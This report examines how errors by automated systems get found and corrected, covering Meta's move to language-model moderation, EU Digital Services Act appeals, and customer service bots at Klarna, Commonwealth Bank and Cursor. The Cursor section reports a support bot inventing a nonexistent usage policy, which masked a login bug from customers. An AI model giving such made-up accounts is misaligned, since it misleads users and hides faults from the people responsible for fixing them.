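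Roberts's point about older tools is also fair, because if an old classifier banned the Hansons, their case is not evidence that language models make more mistakes than people. But Meta refused their appeal in 2026, whichever tool made the original decision. Comparing new tools with human reviewers also doesn't measure how often the old tools are wrong or how many accounts they still disable.

Counting mistakes in a test requires a right answer for each case. In its statement to the Guardian, Meta did not say who decided the right answers. The comparison would be convincing if specialists judged each case carefully, without knowing whether a person or a model had decided it. If Meta instead used its reviewers' past decisions as the right answers, the test would measure how closely the models agreed with those reviewers, including when they were wrong. The result also depends on which people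 the models were compared with, since a contractor with a long queue will probably make more mistakes than an expert with time to think.

The average error rate can hide large differences between languages. In an invented example, human reviewers make mistakes in 5% of decisions in every language, while the models make mistakes in 4% of decisions in the languages they handle well and 7.5% in the others.

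| | Decisions | Mistakes by reviewers | Mistakes by models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages the models handle well | 90,000 | 4,500 | 3,600 | 20% fewer |
| Other languages | 10,000 | 500 | 750 | 50% more |
| All | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,350 | 13% fewer |

Meta's figure of 13% fewer mistakes is an average, so it and employees' complaints about errors outside English could both be true. Results could also differ by kind of violation. Meta's early test on sexual solicitation produced over 60% fewer mistakes. If the later average includes that category and the improvement lasted, the models must have reduced mistakes much less in some other categories, or made more mistakes than people there.

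Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Meta can disable an account after a single violation if it is serious enough, such as posting child exploitation material. For lesser violations it gives strikes, and disables the account when they reach a threshold. McConnell criticised Instagram for having no temporary suspension between a ban on live broadcasts and the permanent loss of the account. Someone can therefore lose an account because a family photograph was mistaken for abuse, but may lose only one post if a joke is mistaken for harassment. A test that counts each as one mistake would not measure this difference, and Meta described its results in terms of content, without mentioning accounts.

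If Meta counted a decision as mistaken only after a successful appeal, it could lower its measured error rate by refusing more appeals. A random audit would avoid that problem, but Meta did not say which method it used. In October the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, concluded that platforms had disclosed little about how such systems work or how companies test them, Wallace reported.

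Even if the 13% figure is correct, it doesn't show how many people stay wrongly banned. If reviewers wrongly disable 1,000 accounts and appeals restore half of them, 500 people stay locked out. Models with 13% fewer mistakes would wrongly disable 870 accounts, leaving 435 people locked out if appeals still restored half, but 522 if appeals restored only 40%. The benefit disappears once the share restored falls below about 43%. Meta would also make as many mistakes as before if the models reviewed about 15% more cases than people had, which is plausible because software can take on extra work cheaply.

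### Elections in Brazil and the United States

In October 2026, some of the accounts with problems belonged to people Meta could not easily ignore. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was running for re-election against Flávio Bolsonaro, and much of the campaign took place on Meta's apps. More than 70% of Brazilians rely on Instagram as their main news source, according to *Meta Moderation Failures Loom Over Brazil's Runoff Presidential Election* (Dias, 2026).

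On 10 October Lula's campaign complained to the Superior Electoral Court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Bolsonaro. It alleged that Meta had restricted sharing of some of Lula's posts, and pointed to Meta's automatic translation, which had turned comments calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner into comments calling him a future president. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors.

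According to Wallace, the court ordered Meta on 15 October to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais, about $98,000, for each day it failed to do so. Four days later it found Meta's response insufficient and gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate. Meta answered with a list of 17 measures. Under one, if software restricted either campaign's ad accounts, a person would check the decision within two hours.

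Hanson had waited a week before receiving a refusal. The campaigns got a fast human check because a court was threatening fines, and the measure covered their ad accounts, not those of ordinary Brazilian users. It is still evidence that Meta can bring back human review when it considers a mistake expensive enough, though doing so for everyone would cost far more.

The case does not establish that language models caused the problems. Faulty translation is separate from moderation, and Meta did not attribute the restrictions to its new reviewing system. The case also did not settle whether Meta's errors favoured one side. Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate and that this undermined Meta's explanation. But a few unrelated faults can affect candidates unevenly by chance, and Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. To distinguish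 bias from chance, the court would need to know how many comparable posts and accounts each side had and how many of them Meta restricted by mistake. Prosecutors said that Meta had not fully complied with the court's rulings, including a requirement to explain how its AI tool handled content about each candidate.

Lula won the runoff on 25 October with 51.8% of valid votes. In early November the court had still not decided whether to fine Meta.

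On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, during the coalition's national day of action to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. Organisers said the account vanished at about 1.30 p.m. Eastern time, at the height of the day's events, and stayed down for around 90 minutes. Its administrators were locked out for several more hours. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said instead that its network security systems had detected someone using a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to read profiles and posts. Meta also blamed automation for wrongly taking down a Florida Senate candidate's page.

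Getting an account back after 90 minutes was slow for a protest that lasts a day, though it would be remarkably fast for most users. Meta already has a programme for such cases, called cross-check, in which a person reviews decisions about designated important accounts before they take effect. The Oversight Board (2026) said it was unclear why the No Kings accounts were not in the programme. It also said that Meta had applied its fraud policies too strictly to Lula's ad accounts and should have passed the problem to a team of expert reviewers.

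Cross-check protects only accounts that someone at Meta has thought to list. A complaint from a president or a national protest movement will usually get attention anyway, so the public learns much more about these mistakes than about those affecting small accounts. After Brazil's 2022 election, the board asked Meta to develop a way to measure its election work and to share the results. Meta often publishes counts of its activity, such as the number of accounts it has removed, but the board said in October 2026 that the company had still not established public measures of how well its enforcement works or where it fails.

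## European appeal rights under the Digital Services Act

Camille Hanson runs her business from Portugal, so when Meta flagged her accounts for deletion without naming the offending post, she had legal rights that Athenia Rodney in the United States did not. The Digital Services Act, a 2022 European Union law, aims to create a way to correct online platforms' errors. It requires platforms to explain decisions against users, hear complaints about those decisions and cooperate with independent bodies that review them.

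### Reasons, complaints and outside rulings

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, applies when a platform removes or demotes a post, stops payments to its author or suspends an account. The platform must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons, including the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. The statement must be precise enough for the user to do so. If press accounts of Hanson's case are complete, Meta's explanation fell short because she could not tell which post to defend.

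Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up, so complaints can reveal violations that a platform missed as well as posts it wrongly removed. A platform that rejects a complaint must tell the user about outside review. Meta told Hanson that she could not request another review. That may have been accurate about Meta's own process, but a user who took it literally would not have sought outside review.

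Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to any certified out-of-court body. National regulators certify these bodies, which must be independent of both platforms and users. The bodies normally have 90 days to decide, and users pay nothing or a nominal fee. The platform pays the body's fees if it loses, and if it wins, it can recover its costs from the user only if the user clearly acted in bad faith. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the ruling is not binding, so users who want an enforceable decision have to go to court.

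### Human supervision of complaints

Article 20(6) requires platforms to have suitably qualified people supervise decisions on complaints, and forbids them to leave those decisions entirely to software. This requirement matters more now that companies such as Meta are giving review work to language models.

The wording leaves room for argument about whether a person must read each complaint. Griffin and Stallman (2024) argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* that people must supervise the complaint-handling system but need not review every decision. They cite a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the law's articles, which calls for systems that are "subject to human review where automated means are used". They propose that well-trained experts study representative samples of decisions and use the results to improve the software.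 They warn that overworked moderators who glance at every complaint will mostly approve whatever the software decided.

Sampling is a better way to find out how often a system is wrong, but it doesn't help a user whose case is not in the sample. Article 20(6) also applies its limit on automation to decisions, which makes the purely systemic reading harder to defend. Griffin and Stallman themselves think people who lose all access to a platform should generally be able to appeal to a human representative.

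They also consider human review of every contested decision impractical. The number of complaints suggests it would be expensive but possible. Users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in the law's first two years, or about 226,000 a day, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Spending three minutes on each would take roughly 2,000 full-time reviewers, while Griffin and Stallman put Facebook's moderation workforce alone at 15,000 worldwide. A disputed ban would need more than three minutes, and the reviewers would have to cover two dozen languages, but even at 15 minutes per complaint, the platforms would need only about 10,000 reviewers in total.

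Platforms reversed 30% of the contested decisions, or almost 50 million. This is by far the most productive part of the law for the people affected. The share may have risen since. Maynard analysed platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they decided, or 17.7 million of 45.3 million. These figures exclude Google Search, which reported 17.8 million complaints but not their outcomes. Neither percentage measures how many of the mistakes led a platform to change its software.

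### Rulings without evidence

Far fewer disputes reach the outside bodies. One of the largest is Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. According to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*, it received more than 24,000 disputes in a year. About 12,400 were eligible, meaning they fell within its scope and came with enough information. The centre does not take cases about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so it could not have helped Rodney even if she had lived in Europe. Nor could it have helped many of the people who told the Oversight Board that Meta had falsely accused them of posting such material.

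For each eligible dispute, the centre asks the platform for the content, which in a suspension case is the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Reviewers then judge whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. In March 2025, a Romanian user challenged a TikTok suspension for hate speech. TikTok supplied the post in May, and the reviewers found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok later told the centre that it had carried out the ruling.

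Most cases end without a review of the content. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may make a default decision, which is a ruling for the user because the centre lacks the material to review. If the post is still online, the centre can view it through the user's link instead. By the end of March 2026, the centre had reviewed content in 2,907 cases, overturning 1,714 of the platforms' decisions and upholding 1,193. It had made 7,378 default decisions.

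| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decisions after review | Overturn rate | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of an account | over 5,000 | under 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |
| Removal of the user's content | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Failure to remove reported content | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| All disputes, including a few about pages and groups | 12,400 | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

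The process works worst for account suspensions. Users sent more than 14,000 requests to review them, and fewer than 150 led to a decision based on content. Meta provided the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts.

Default decisions favour the user for good reason, since a platform could otherwise win every case by not replying. Courts often treat defendants who fail to appear in much the same way. But a default decision is evidence only that the platform did not supply the material. It does not indicate whether the suspension was a mistake, because the centre would issue the same ruling whether the user had posted a holiday photograph or a death threat.

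The missing evidence leaves a very wide range of possible error rates, even among the disputes the centre decided. Platforms were wrong in 1,714 of 10,285 cases (17%) if all their decisions in the default cases were correct, and in 9,092 (88%) if all of those decisions were mistaken. The range for suspensions is so wide that it is close to useless. The centre's figures for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok show 45 suspensions overturned and 87 upheld, so the share of wrongful suspensions among 5,000 eligible disputes could be from about 1% to 98%.

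The 35% overturn rate for reviewed suspensions cannot be applied to unreviewed ones either, because platforms hold the posts and so determine which cases the centre can review. A platform that sent posts only for the suspensions it was sure about would lower its own overturn rate. There is no evidence that any platform does this, but even without deliberate selection, the posts that are easiest to find may differ from the rest.

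Default decisions may not help the user much either. Every week the centre hears from people who won by default and are frustrated because they wanted someone to look at their case. A default ruling also gives the platform no reason to think it made a mistake. The platform can ignore the ruling and lose little more than the fee.

### Why platforms don't send the content

YouTube sent no content during the centre's first reporting period, from November 2024 to August 2025, so the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes. According to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, a YouTube spokesperson said the centre had not put in place "the privacy safeguards necessary" for sharing users' data. Courthouse News reported that the company wanted an agreement that complied with EU data protection law and pointed out that creators could use its own appeals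 system.

This concern was reasonable, since a removed video can contain personal information about people who never agreed to share it with a dispute body. YouTube and the centre have since signed an agreement, but little has changed. Between October 2025 and September 2026, the centre requested more than 850 pieces of content from Google, YouTube's owner, and received two, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

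In some suspension cases, platforms say that they cannot locate the content. The centre objects that users have supplied all the details that the platforms agreed were necessary. Still, the difficulty may be real. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, describes platforms that struggle to trace a decision from start to finish and compile a user's history of violations, particularly if several teams and systems handled the case. If a platform really cannot find the post behind a suspension, it cannot properly review the suspension internally either.

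Some platforms also dispute the scope of the law. Article 20 covers decisions that a platform makes because of information the user provided, such as a post. Some platforms have argued that Article 21 does not cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules, but the centre disagrees. YouTube maintains that the law does not cover comments.

The dispute bodies also reject many cases. User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, received 8,749 cases in the period that Eder and colleagues examined and declared 4,281 inadmissible, about half of them because they fell outside Article 21. Hungary's dispute body rejected cases about accounts suspended after hacking because it could not identify a separate decision to challenge. Platforms are therefore not alone in finding the scope of Article 21 unclear, but it's hard to see how that excuses them from sending content when they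 accept that the law applies.

Cost is another complaint. The eleven certified bodies now operating are free for users, and platforms pay whether they win or lose. In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue that these fees reward the number of disputes a body handles more than the quality of its decisions. The law offers some protection, since fees may not exceed a body's costs and its members' pay may not depend on who wins. But users can choose which body hears their dispute, so each body has some reason to please them. Sullivan and colleagues call for empirical research on the problem, which would be more useful than assuming that the bodies are or are not neutral.

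### What a 59% overturn rate measures

In the cases it could review, Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. It concluded that users should not assume the platform got it right and that challenging a decision is worthwhile, which is sound advice for someone with a grievance. The 59% figure does not show how often platforms are wrong across all their decisions, because people choose which decisions to dispute, as they did with YouTube's appeals in 2020, and the disputed cases are not a fair sample.

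The centre's figure also combines different kinds of complaint. Nearly three-quarters of the reviewed cases were about content that a platform had left up, and about half were about alleged hate speech that stayed online. The 59% therefore mostly measures disputed failures to remove content, though readers could easily mistake it for the share of unjust removals and bans.

The overturn rate also depends on who brings the cases. Three campaigning organisations, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes, and the centre sided with them 68% of the time. Without their cases, the overall overturn rate would have been about 54%. These organisations know the platforms' rules and look for posts that break them, so their high success rate is unsurprising.

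The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its reviewed cases, mostly about hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that platforms had not assessed at all. A single report cannot show that software handles a language badly, but an organisation that collects hundreds of examples can give a platform good reason to check. Measuring how often the software fails would require a random sample of Slovak posts.

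The centre's overturn rate can change with the mix of disputes, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean that platforms have become less accurate. Between October 2025 and September 2026, a period that partly overlaps with the earlier one, the centre received 43,000 disputes and its overturn rate reached 74%. It had begun taking fraud cases in December 2025, and these became the largest group of eligible disputes from April onwards. According to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026), the centre found violations in 86% of the reported scams it reviewed after platforms had left them up. If the overturn rate in all other cases had stayed at 59%, scams would have had to make up 56% of reviewed cases to explain the whole increase. A smaller share would explain part of it.

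Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. These indicators need not depend on who complains, but the article prescribes no method, and a figure based on successful appeals would miss errors that nobody appealed.

### Whether platforms follow the rulings

A ruling corrects a mistake only if the platform acts on it. User Rights asks platforms what they did and reports an overall "effectiveness" rate of 64.9%. The rate was near 90% for TikTok and around 13% for Meta's platforms.

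Eder and colleagues explain that these figures, often understood as implementation rates, also count cases where the platform corrected itself early in the proceedings and cases where User Rights agreed with the platform, which leaves nothing to implement. A platform that won half its cases and ignored every ruling in the other half would score 50%. User Rights also calculates how often complainants get what they asked for, which was 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta. The gap between TikTok and Meta is very large on both measures.

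Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, a company that sells software and advice on content moderation. Both organisations stand to gain if platforms take outside dispute settlement seriously, which may have influenced the article's optimistic view of its benefits. This interest is a weaker reason to doubt the comparison between platforms, because a 13% rate makes User Rights' own service look ineffective, although publishing it does put pressure on Meta. The comparison can also be checked against the platforms' own reports, since Article 24 requires them to report the share of disputes in which they implemented the ruling.

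Appeals Centre Europe's experience suggests that TikTok's high score does not extend to every kind of case. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three campaigning organisations, and about two-thirds went against the platform. It knew of only a handful that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube had carried out. In another case, it ruled against TikTok over an AI-voiced news video about the war in Ukraine, but the video was still online in mid-April 2026. Platforms that comply can also be slow. Meta restored a Czech photographer's picture in March 2026, after a dispute that began in December.

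### Pressure on Meta

Users also report many of the same problems directly to regulators. Germany's coordinator for the Digital Services Act received 2,033 complaints about possible violations in 2025, mainly about poorly explained suspensions and opaque removals, according to heise online's *DSA Report*. Ströbele Romero reported in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (October 2026) that Meta was still suspending accounts of people and organisations without clear reasons. Many of the accounts belonged to queer or progressive users, and critics accused Meta of censorship. As with the Brazilian election, a list of affected accounts cannot show whether Meta treats one group worse than another.

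The European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, has concentrated on making complaints easier to file. On 30 November 2026 it made a set of commitments by Meta legally binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Within four months, users must be able to reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks, instead of the previous 11 to 20. The commitments also cover Meta's internal complaints system. They should lead to more reports and complaints, including from people who would have given up during the longer process.

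Four days after Meta avoided a possible fine, Ströbele Romero (2026) pointed out in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that the problem of unjustified suspensions remains unsolved. Appeals Centre Europe noted some improvement in Meta's sharing of content from suspended accounts in November. It and other dispute bodies are discussing common standards with platforms, regulators and the Commission. For now, reviewers may still rule in favour of a user who has lost an account without ever having seen the post.

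## Customer service bots at Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Cursor

European users who lose a social media account can ask for a formal review, but someone with a wrong bill or a missing parcel usually phones the company or opens a chat. Customer service staff therefore learn about many mistakes before anyone else. Companies increasingly use a bot for that first conversation, as Meta has done with its support assistant.

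A human agent who hears about the same double charge from three customers in one morning may suspect a fault in the billing system and message the team that runs it. Agents also override company policy, for instance by waiving a late fee when the bill went to an old address. If they record their reasons, a run of waived fees can alert managers to a bad rule. At Amazon, agents have had the authority to take a faulty product off sale.

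Little of this work appears in a job description. The Forrester analyst Betsy Summers said that companies that hand tasks to AI often miss the invisible work their employees did (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants workers back*). Experts also told Bussewitz that companies often document their procedures poorly. A bot built from those documents will lack whatever the staff never wrote down.

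Agents who can bend the rules may give way to whoever argues longest. In *Can AI Customer Service Actually Replace Humans?*, Morine reports that Terra Higginson of Info-Tech Research Group compares refund disputes to a court case, in which a judge applies the law without going back and forth. A bot can apply a refund policy evenly and spare staff abuse from customers. But if the bot never makes exceptions, managers have none to learn from when the policy is bad.

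### Counting customers who gave up

Companies often judge a bot by its containment rate, the share of contacts that never reach a human agent. They can calculate it from their own logs, and each contained contact saves an agent's time.

Suppose a company receives 100,000 chats in a month and 70,000 never reach a person. Its containment rate is 70%. If a fifth of those 70,000 customers gave up, the company counts 14,000 failures as successes.

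The company can raise its containment rate by making the service worse. In the second column below, it hides the button for reaching an agent, and 10,000 of the customers who would have pressed it give up instead.

| | Button easy to find | Button hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Customers who reach a person | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Problems the bot solves | 56,000 | 56,000 |
| Customers who give up | 14,000 | 24,000 |
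| Containment rate | 70% | 80% |

The bot solves no more problems than before, but its score improves by ten points. The company also loses 10,000 conversations in which an agent might have noticed a fault.

The assumption that a fifth of customers give up is invented, but not outlandish. Morine cites Qualtrics data in which about 20% of consumers who had used AI customer service got no benefit from it. That figure is not a share of contained chats, and Qualtrics has an interest in the subject because it sells software for measuring customer experience. A company that wants its own figure has to find out what happened to customers after the chat ended.

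### What Klarna measured

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, became the best-known example of automated customer service. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats, according to FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. Klarna said the assistant did as much work as 700 full-time agents and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. It also said customers made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. OpenAI published the same figures, but it supplied the underlying AI, so it was not an independent source.

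The number of conversations and the 700-agent figure measure how much work the assistant did. The other figures come closer to measuring how well it did that work, but each has a weakness.

Klarna attributed the 25% fall in repeat inquiries to more accurate answers. That is plausible, but repeat inquiries also fall when more customers give up. If 1,000 customers leave with an unsolved problem and 40% try again, the company records 400 repeat inquiries. If the bot leaves the same 1,000 problems unsolved but only 30% of customers try again, the company records 300, a 25% fall with no improvement in the answers.

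The satisfaction scores for the bot and the human agents may come from different kinds of question. Many of Klarna's inquiries are simple and repetitive, the Forrester analyst Kate Leggett told Customer Experience Dive, and the harder ones go to people. Customers with easy questions are probably easier to please, so a bot that only matches the agents' scores could be doing worse than they would on the same questions.

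*As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) describes an early outside test of Klarna's bot by the technology writer Gergely Orosz. He found that the bot recited Klarna's documentation, made nothing up and quickly passed him to human support. Orosz was underwhelmed and called it a filter in front of customer support. The result is still mildly reassuring, because errors are easier to catch when a bot gives up quickly and an agent hears about the problem than when it keeps the customer talking to it without resolving anything.

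### What Klarna said about quality

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". He said customers should always be able to reach a person (*Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, The Star, 2025). He gave no figures for the decline in quality.

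That month Klarna also reported that satisfaction had stayed steady after the assistant's launch. Klarna's customer service cost per transaction had fallen from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025, according to Customer Experience Dive. The chief executive's remark and the company's figures could both be right. If most customers have simple questions and get quick answers, average satisfaction can stay steady while service gets worse for the few with complicated problems. Leggett said that customers had complained of generic answers and a bot that could not handle nuanced questions, and that Klarna had laid off agents with institutional knowledge.

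Press reports of a U-turn exaggerated the change. Klarna still had a few thousand human agents through outside contractors, and the new scheme began with two people, who logged in remotely when they wanted to work. The company hoped the new workforce would eventually replace the contractors' agents. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and still wasn't replacing most employees who left.

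By November 2025 Klarna said that the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, with customer satisfaction still on a par with human agents. Its spending on customer service and operations rose to $50 million in the third quarter, from $42 million a year earlier. This increase doesn't necessarily contradict the savings claim, because the number of active users grew by 32% over the same period and spending per user fell by about 10%.

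Klarna has continued to expand its use of AI. On 17 November 2026 it gave a small group of users an assistant that helps with shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*. In its first-quarter results, Klarna (2026) reported revenue of nearly $1.4 million per employee, four times the 2022 level. None of the published figures from 2024 to 2026 described here is a count of wrong answers, so they cannot show whether quality fell or by how much.

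Klarna was also unusual in trying to replace so much human work. Only 20% of the 321 customer service leaders surveyed by the research firm Gartner in October 2025 had cut staff because of AI, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026).

### Disputed call numbers at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new voice bot that talks to callers. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. Staff told their union, the Finance Sector Union, that calls were rising. Managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones, the union wrote in *WIN*.

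The union complained that the bank would not disclose its call volumes and took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. On 21 August the bank reversed the cuts. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised to the 45 employees, who could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payout.

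The bank's statement to Information Age did not mention call volumes. The union said management admitted it had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for months. The Market Online also reported that calls had gone up. The union had an interest in this account, but it fits the bank's reversal better than a lasting fall in calls would.

The bank's claim about the bot could still have been true. Suppose weekly calls would have grown from 50,000 to 55,000 without the bot, but grew to 53,000 with it. The bot would have saved 2,000 calls a week, even though agents received 3,000 more than before. A bank needs to know how many calls remain to decide how many people it needs, and it can't learn that from a count of the calls the bot handled.

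Even without the rise in calls, a reduction of 2,000 calls a week looks small beside 45 job cuts. It comes to about nine calls per person per working day, and the bot was supposed to take the simple ones. But some of the 45 did other work. Kathryn Sullivan, who had been at the bank for 25 years, had spent the last few helping to train a chatbot called Bumblebee, according to *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), a self-published article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. When Bumblebee could not answer a customer, Sullivan and her colleagues took over, wrote the correct answer and used it to improve the system.

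The bank had therefore planned to remove at least one person who found and corrected its chatbot's failures.

Workers helped expose Commonwealth Bank's mistake in planning to cut 45 jobs. They could see the queues and the overtime, and their union gave them a way to challenge what the bank said. The jobs were a small part of a contact centre workforce of about 2,400. If the bank had automated nearly all of the centre's work, far fewer people could have noticed the mistake.

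### The policy that Cursor never had

In April 2025 Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, logged some users out when they switched between devices. One of them emailed customer support and received a reply from a bot, signed "Sam". The reply said, according to eWeek, that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", but Cursor had no such policy.

The user posted about the reply on Reddit. Others took it as confirmation of a real change, and several said they were cancelling their subscriptions, according to dev.ua. Fortune reported that users were also discussing the logouts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Three hours later, a Cursor representative replied on Reddit that people could use as many machines as they liked.

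Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, apologised and blamed an incorrect response from the support bot. He said Anysphere had recently changed how it secured users' sessions. The company was investigating whether that change had caused the logouts, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. Anysphere also began to label AI replies to support emails.

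A bug was logging people out, and the bot's email hid it by wrongly describing the logouts as intended. A customer who believed the email had no reason to report a bug, and the exchange would have counted as a success in Anysphere's containment rate.

A human agent might also have invented an explanation, but one who did not recognise the policy could have asked a colleague. After several similar emails, the agent would probably have wondered what had changed.

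Anysphere learned of the mistake within hours, whereas Jake Moffatt spent months trying to get Air Canada to honour its chatbot's answer. The fault affected many Cursor users at once. They were programmers who knew which forums to complain on, and company staff replied there. They could also cancel easily, and they explained why they were leaving. Public forums are much less likely to expose a wrong answer about one person's pension or electricity bill, because other customers cannot tell that it is wrong.

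### Faults in the transcripts

Bots could in principle make errors easier to find. A bot can save the full text of every conversation, whereas an agent may summarise a ten-minute call in one line. A company could search its transcripts for a phrase such as "logged out" and find a hundred similar reports that might otherwise have been spread across many agents. After discovering the invented Cursor policy, Anysphere could have searched Sam's emails for other customers who got the same answer. Software can now transcribe phone calls too, so bots have less of an advantage over human agents than they used to.

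Companies can also use transcripts to check a random sample of conversations. In the earlier example, reviewers could read 400 of the 70,000 contained chats. If 80 of those customers had left without a solution, the company could estimate that about 20% of all contained chats had failed, give or take four percentage points. That would be about 11,000 to 17,000 customers. At ten minutes per chat, the review would take one person less than two weeks.

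People still have to read a bot's conversations to find its errors. Sullivan's account of Bumblebee is evidence that Commonwealth Bank had people correct its bot using failed conversations. This method depended on the bot detecting that it could not answer, so it would not have caught a confident false answer like Sam's, which looks like a normal reply unless the reader knows the company's real policy. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, suggested to Bussewitz that rehired workers could audit a chatbot's conversations and recommend improvements. Employees who used to answer the same questions would be well qualified to do this.

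A transcript also ends when the customer leaves, so if the last message explains how to claim a refund, a reviewer cannot tell whether the customer got the money or gave up. To find out, the company would have to match the chat with its payment records or contact the customer. Transcripts also omit people who saw the bot and never started a conversation.

### Keeping agents and giving them AI

Companies can also use AI to help agents instead of replacing them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied this in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). A software company gave its support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats, and the agents could use, edit or ignore each suggestion. The company introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet. Their data covered 5,172 agents.

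Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most experienced became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. Customers were also less likely to ask for a manager. Better service is a likelier explanation for this than customers giving up, because the number of resolved problems rose at the same time.

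This arrangement keeps an error signal that a bot working alone doesn't produce. When an agent overrides a suggestion, the company can record the rejected text beside the reply the agent sent. An agent who notices a fault can still tell another team.

The benefit depends on agents continuing to use their own judgment. Quality declined slightly among the best agents, who may have accepted suggestions that were worse than what they would have written themselves. Their own replies are also useful for improving the assistant, because it learned from past conversations. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which individual agents seldom saw but which appeared often enough in the data for the assistant to learn from. A completely new fault has no past answers to learn from, so someone has to work out the first one.

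The study does not compare assisted agents with a bot working alone, so it cannot show which makes fewer mistakes. The 15% gain is much smaller than the savings a company might expect from automating two-thirds of its chats.

### Laws on reaching a person

Spain has passed one of the more detailed laws on access to human agents. Law 10/2025 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) forbids companies from offering only automated customer service. A customer who contacts a company by phone or online must be able to ask for a person at any point. A dissatisfied customer can then ask for a supervisor or a quality department.

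The law covers basic services such as energy, water, transport and post, along with large companies in other sectors. It applies to foreign companies that sell in Spain. Banks and other financial companies follow their own sector's rules first. The law took effect on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to Monlex (2026).

Companies must answer 95% of requests for a person "on average" in under three minutes. This wording mixes a limit on the wait for 95% of requests with a limit on the average wait. Suppose 90 of 100 callers wait one minute and the other ten wait 15 minutes. The average wait is 2.4 minutes, but only 90% of callers got an answer within three minutes. The law firm Clifford Chance's guide *Los servicios de atención al cliente* (2026) describes the similar rule for phone calls simply as an average of under three minutes, which this company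 would meet. Reading the rule as an average would let companies leave a minority of callers waiting for a long time.

The law also counts any statement that a product or service was defective as a complaint, so a company cannot lower its complaint figures by labelling complaints "incidents" internally. Customers get a reference number and can ask for written proof of what they reported. The company must answer every point in the complaint and may not send a generic reply.

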